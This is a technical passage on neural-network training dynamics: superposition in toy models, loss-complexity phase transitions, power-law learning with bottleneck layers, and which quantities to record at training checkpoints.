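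Researchers have studied training more closely in storage networks, which only reproduce their inputs, than in networks that compute. Elhage and colleagues tracked how much of a dimension each feature occupied. In one network, every feature ended up paired with another that pointed in the opposite direction. During training, some features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that a smooth loss curve in a larger network may consist of many small drops like these.

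"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network trained to store six features in three dimensions. The features formed two groups of three, and those in the same group tended to be active together. The network first learned the linear solution that principal component analysis would give. It then rearranged the features in distinct stages until they formed an octahedron, with features from different groups at opposite corners.

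In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) analysed such jumps mathematically in a model with six features, two dimensions, ReLUs on the outputs and one active feature at a time. Several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction, so training can slow down near them.

Their theory compares solutions by loss L and by a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient, λ. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the solution. Adding a sixth feature to a pentagon fixes two more weights and a bias, which raises λ by 1.5. For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter values by how well they explain n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest

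nL + λ log n

The last two columns below apply this formula, ignoring smaller terms.

| Solution | L | λ | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 0.069 | 7 | 39 | 752 |
| Pentagon, sixth output set to its average | 0.062 | 8.5 | 45 | 696 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 44 | 560 |

With few examples, the pentagon wins because it is simpler. With more, the lower loss of the hexagon matters more.

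Ordinary training doesn't calculate this sum, and its progress is measured in steps instead of sample size. Even so, Chen, Lau and colleagues found that the loss and the estimated λ stayed roughly level between sudden changes, when the loss fell and λ rose. They propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each change. The experiments support a connection between the two but don't establish that one causes the other.

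The polygons shouldn't carry over to computed functions. Rotating all the stored directions together changes nothing in this network, but rotating the inputs to a layer of ReLUs changes which neurons are active. The comparison of loss and complexity applies more generally. It might explain why squared error produces the naive ReLU solution, since λ would determine which of the solutions with equal loss is learned. Checking this would require λ for both the naive and the shared solutions.

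There is already some evidence that networks learn nonlinear functions in steps. According to Chen, Lau and colleagues, Abbe and others showed in 2023 that gradient descent moves from one critical point to another and fits increasingly complex functions, for one class of functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. That result requires particular input data and doesn't address whether the functions share neurons.

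### Learning features in parallel

Even storage networks don't always learn in jumps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that a narrow layer can make a network learn many features at once. Their task has 1,024 features, some much more frequent than others. The correct output is each feature multiplied by a fixed importance, so the network has no nonlinear function to learn.

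Without a bottleneck, each feature has its own number to learn, and frequent features come first. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(-a) and its importance is i^(-b), the loss in the middle of training falls as t^(-α), where t is training time and

α = (a + 2b - 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, α is about 0.09, so halving the loss requires multiplying the training time by about 2,000. With a bottleneck, α was about 1 for all the frequencies and importances tested, so doubling the training time was enough to halve the loss.

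In the bottleneck network, a fixed random matrix gives each feature a direction wᵢ in a space of K dimensions. Training adjusts one K × K matrix B, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the result to 1,024 outputs. When feature j is active, training adds a multiple of wⱼwⱼᵀ to B. This also changes the weight from feature i to its own output by an amount proportional to (wᵢ · wⱼ)². A square can't be negative, so learning a frequent feature also helps the rare ones.

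That square averages 1/K. With K = 512, a = 1.1 and equal importances, the rarest feature initially gets about 22 times as much help from other features' examples as from its own. The bottleneck therefore reduces the ratio between the learning speeds of the most frequent and rarest features from about 2,000 to about 90. These estimates cover only the first updates and ignore the ReLUs on the outputs. The same updates also create interference, so the narrower network's loss eventually levels off at a higher value.

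One weakness of the comparison is that the bottleneck network has output biases and ReLUs, while the network without a bottleneck has neither. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions, and they can't yet explain its value. In a simplified linear version, every feature has the same learning rate, but the loss decays exponentially instead of as 1/t. The exponent stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 when the random directions were trainable, so it doesn't depend on keeping them fixed.

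This mechanism probably doesn't apply to the elementwise ReLU network. There, training on an example of feature j mainly changes the input weights from feature j and the readout weights to output j, so it does little to help the network learn feature i. The published experiments couldn't test this because all their features were equally frequent. Making some features rarer and recording when the network learns each one would show whether sharing neurons helps it learn the rare ones faster.

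### What to record at each checkpoint

The published evidence on networks that compute more functions than they have neurons comes from the end of training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the final weights of the elementwise ReLU network, Newgas describes those of the all-pairs AND network, and Gibson's post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes those of the set-membership network. These networks are small, so retraining them with saved checkpoints should take little compute.

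The checkpoints would have to start early. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained for 100,000 steps, with initial input weights between -0.1 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, Adam changes a weight by about 0.01 per step under a steady gradient, so a weight could go from zero to its typical final value of 0.34 in about 34 steps. Saving the weights only every thousand steps might miss the period when the codewords form.

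A useful measurement is the overlap between the final codewords and the initial weights. The 100 codewords contain about 550 positive weights. If the initial signs don't matter, about half of these weights should have started positive, give or take two percentage points. A share close to 100 per cent would mean that training mostly selects from weights that were already positive. The initial signs should matter most with very sparse inputs, because a neuron with a negative weight to a feature outputs zero when that feature is positive and nothing else is active. At p = 0.02, at least one other feature is active in 86 per cent of the cases where a given feature is active. It may switch the neuron on, which gives training a chance to reverse the sign.

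Restarting training from a checkpoint with different random batches would show when the codewords become fixed. If the restarted runs end with nearly identical codewords, the codewords were already settled at that checkpoint, since two unrelated codewords of this length share about 0.6 neurons on average. This test matters because the outcome of training on some tasks depends heavily on the starting point, as it did for the name-pair network.

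Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim count a weight as part of a codeword if it is above 0.05. This threshold does not work at the start of training, because a quarter of their random initial weights exceed it, which would give each feature a codeword of about 12 neurons. A better measure of the separation between large and small weights is the distance between the averages of the two groups, divided by the typical spread within them. It is about 3.5 for the initial weights, split at zero, and about 8.4 for the final groups.

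Newgas uses a similar score, which is 1 when a neuron's weights take exactly two values. Evenly spread weights already score about 0.875, so only the change from the starting score is informative. In the all-pairs network, the loss might also improve before the two values appear, because even a random hidden layer makes the ANDs partly readable. Training a new readout on each saved hidden layer would distinguish improvements in the hidden layer from improvements in the readout, and would also identify runs in which the first layer never leaves its initial values.

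We therefore can't determine when the circuit formed from the point at which an AND becomes readable. For the set-membership network, a more specific sign would be its negative output weights lining up with its positive input weights.

Each checkpoint of the elementwise ReLU network should include each feature's error and each output's slope. Equal errors across features aren't enough to show that the circuit has formed, because the untrained network has them too, but the slope starts near zero and reaches 0.81 with the fourth-power loss. With squared error, a divergence in the features' errors would show when the network begins to favour half of the features.

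Averages can hide failures, too. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an example in which the expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹, yet the layer gets at least one output wrong on most inputs. Such an extreme case requires an enormous number of outputs, but a milder one can occur in a toy model. With 4,950 ANDs, a layer that gets one wrong on every input has an error rate of only 0.02 per cent. The results for each checkpoint should therefore include the largest error and the share of inputs on which every output is right.
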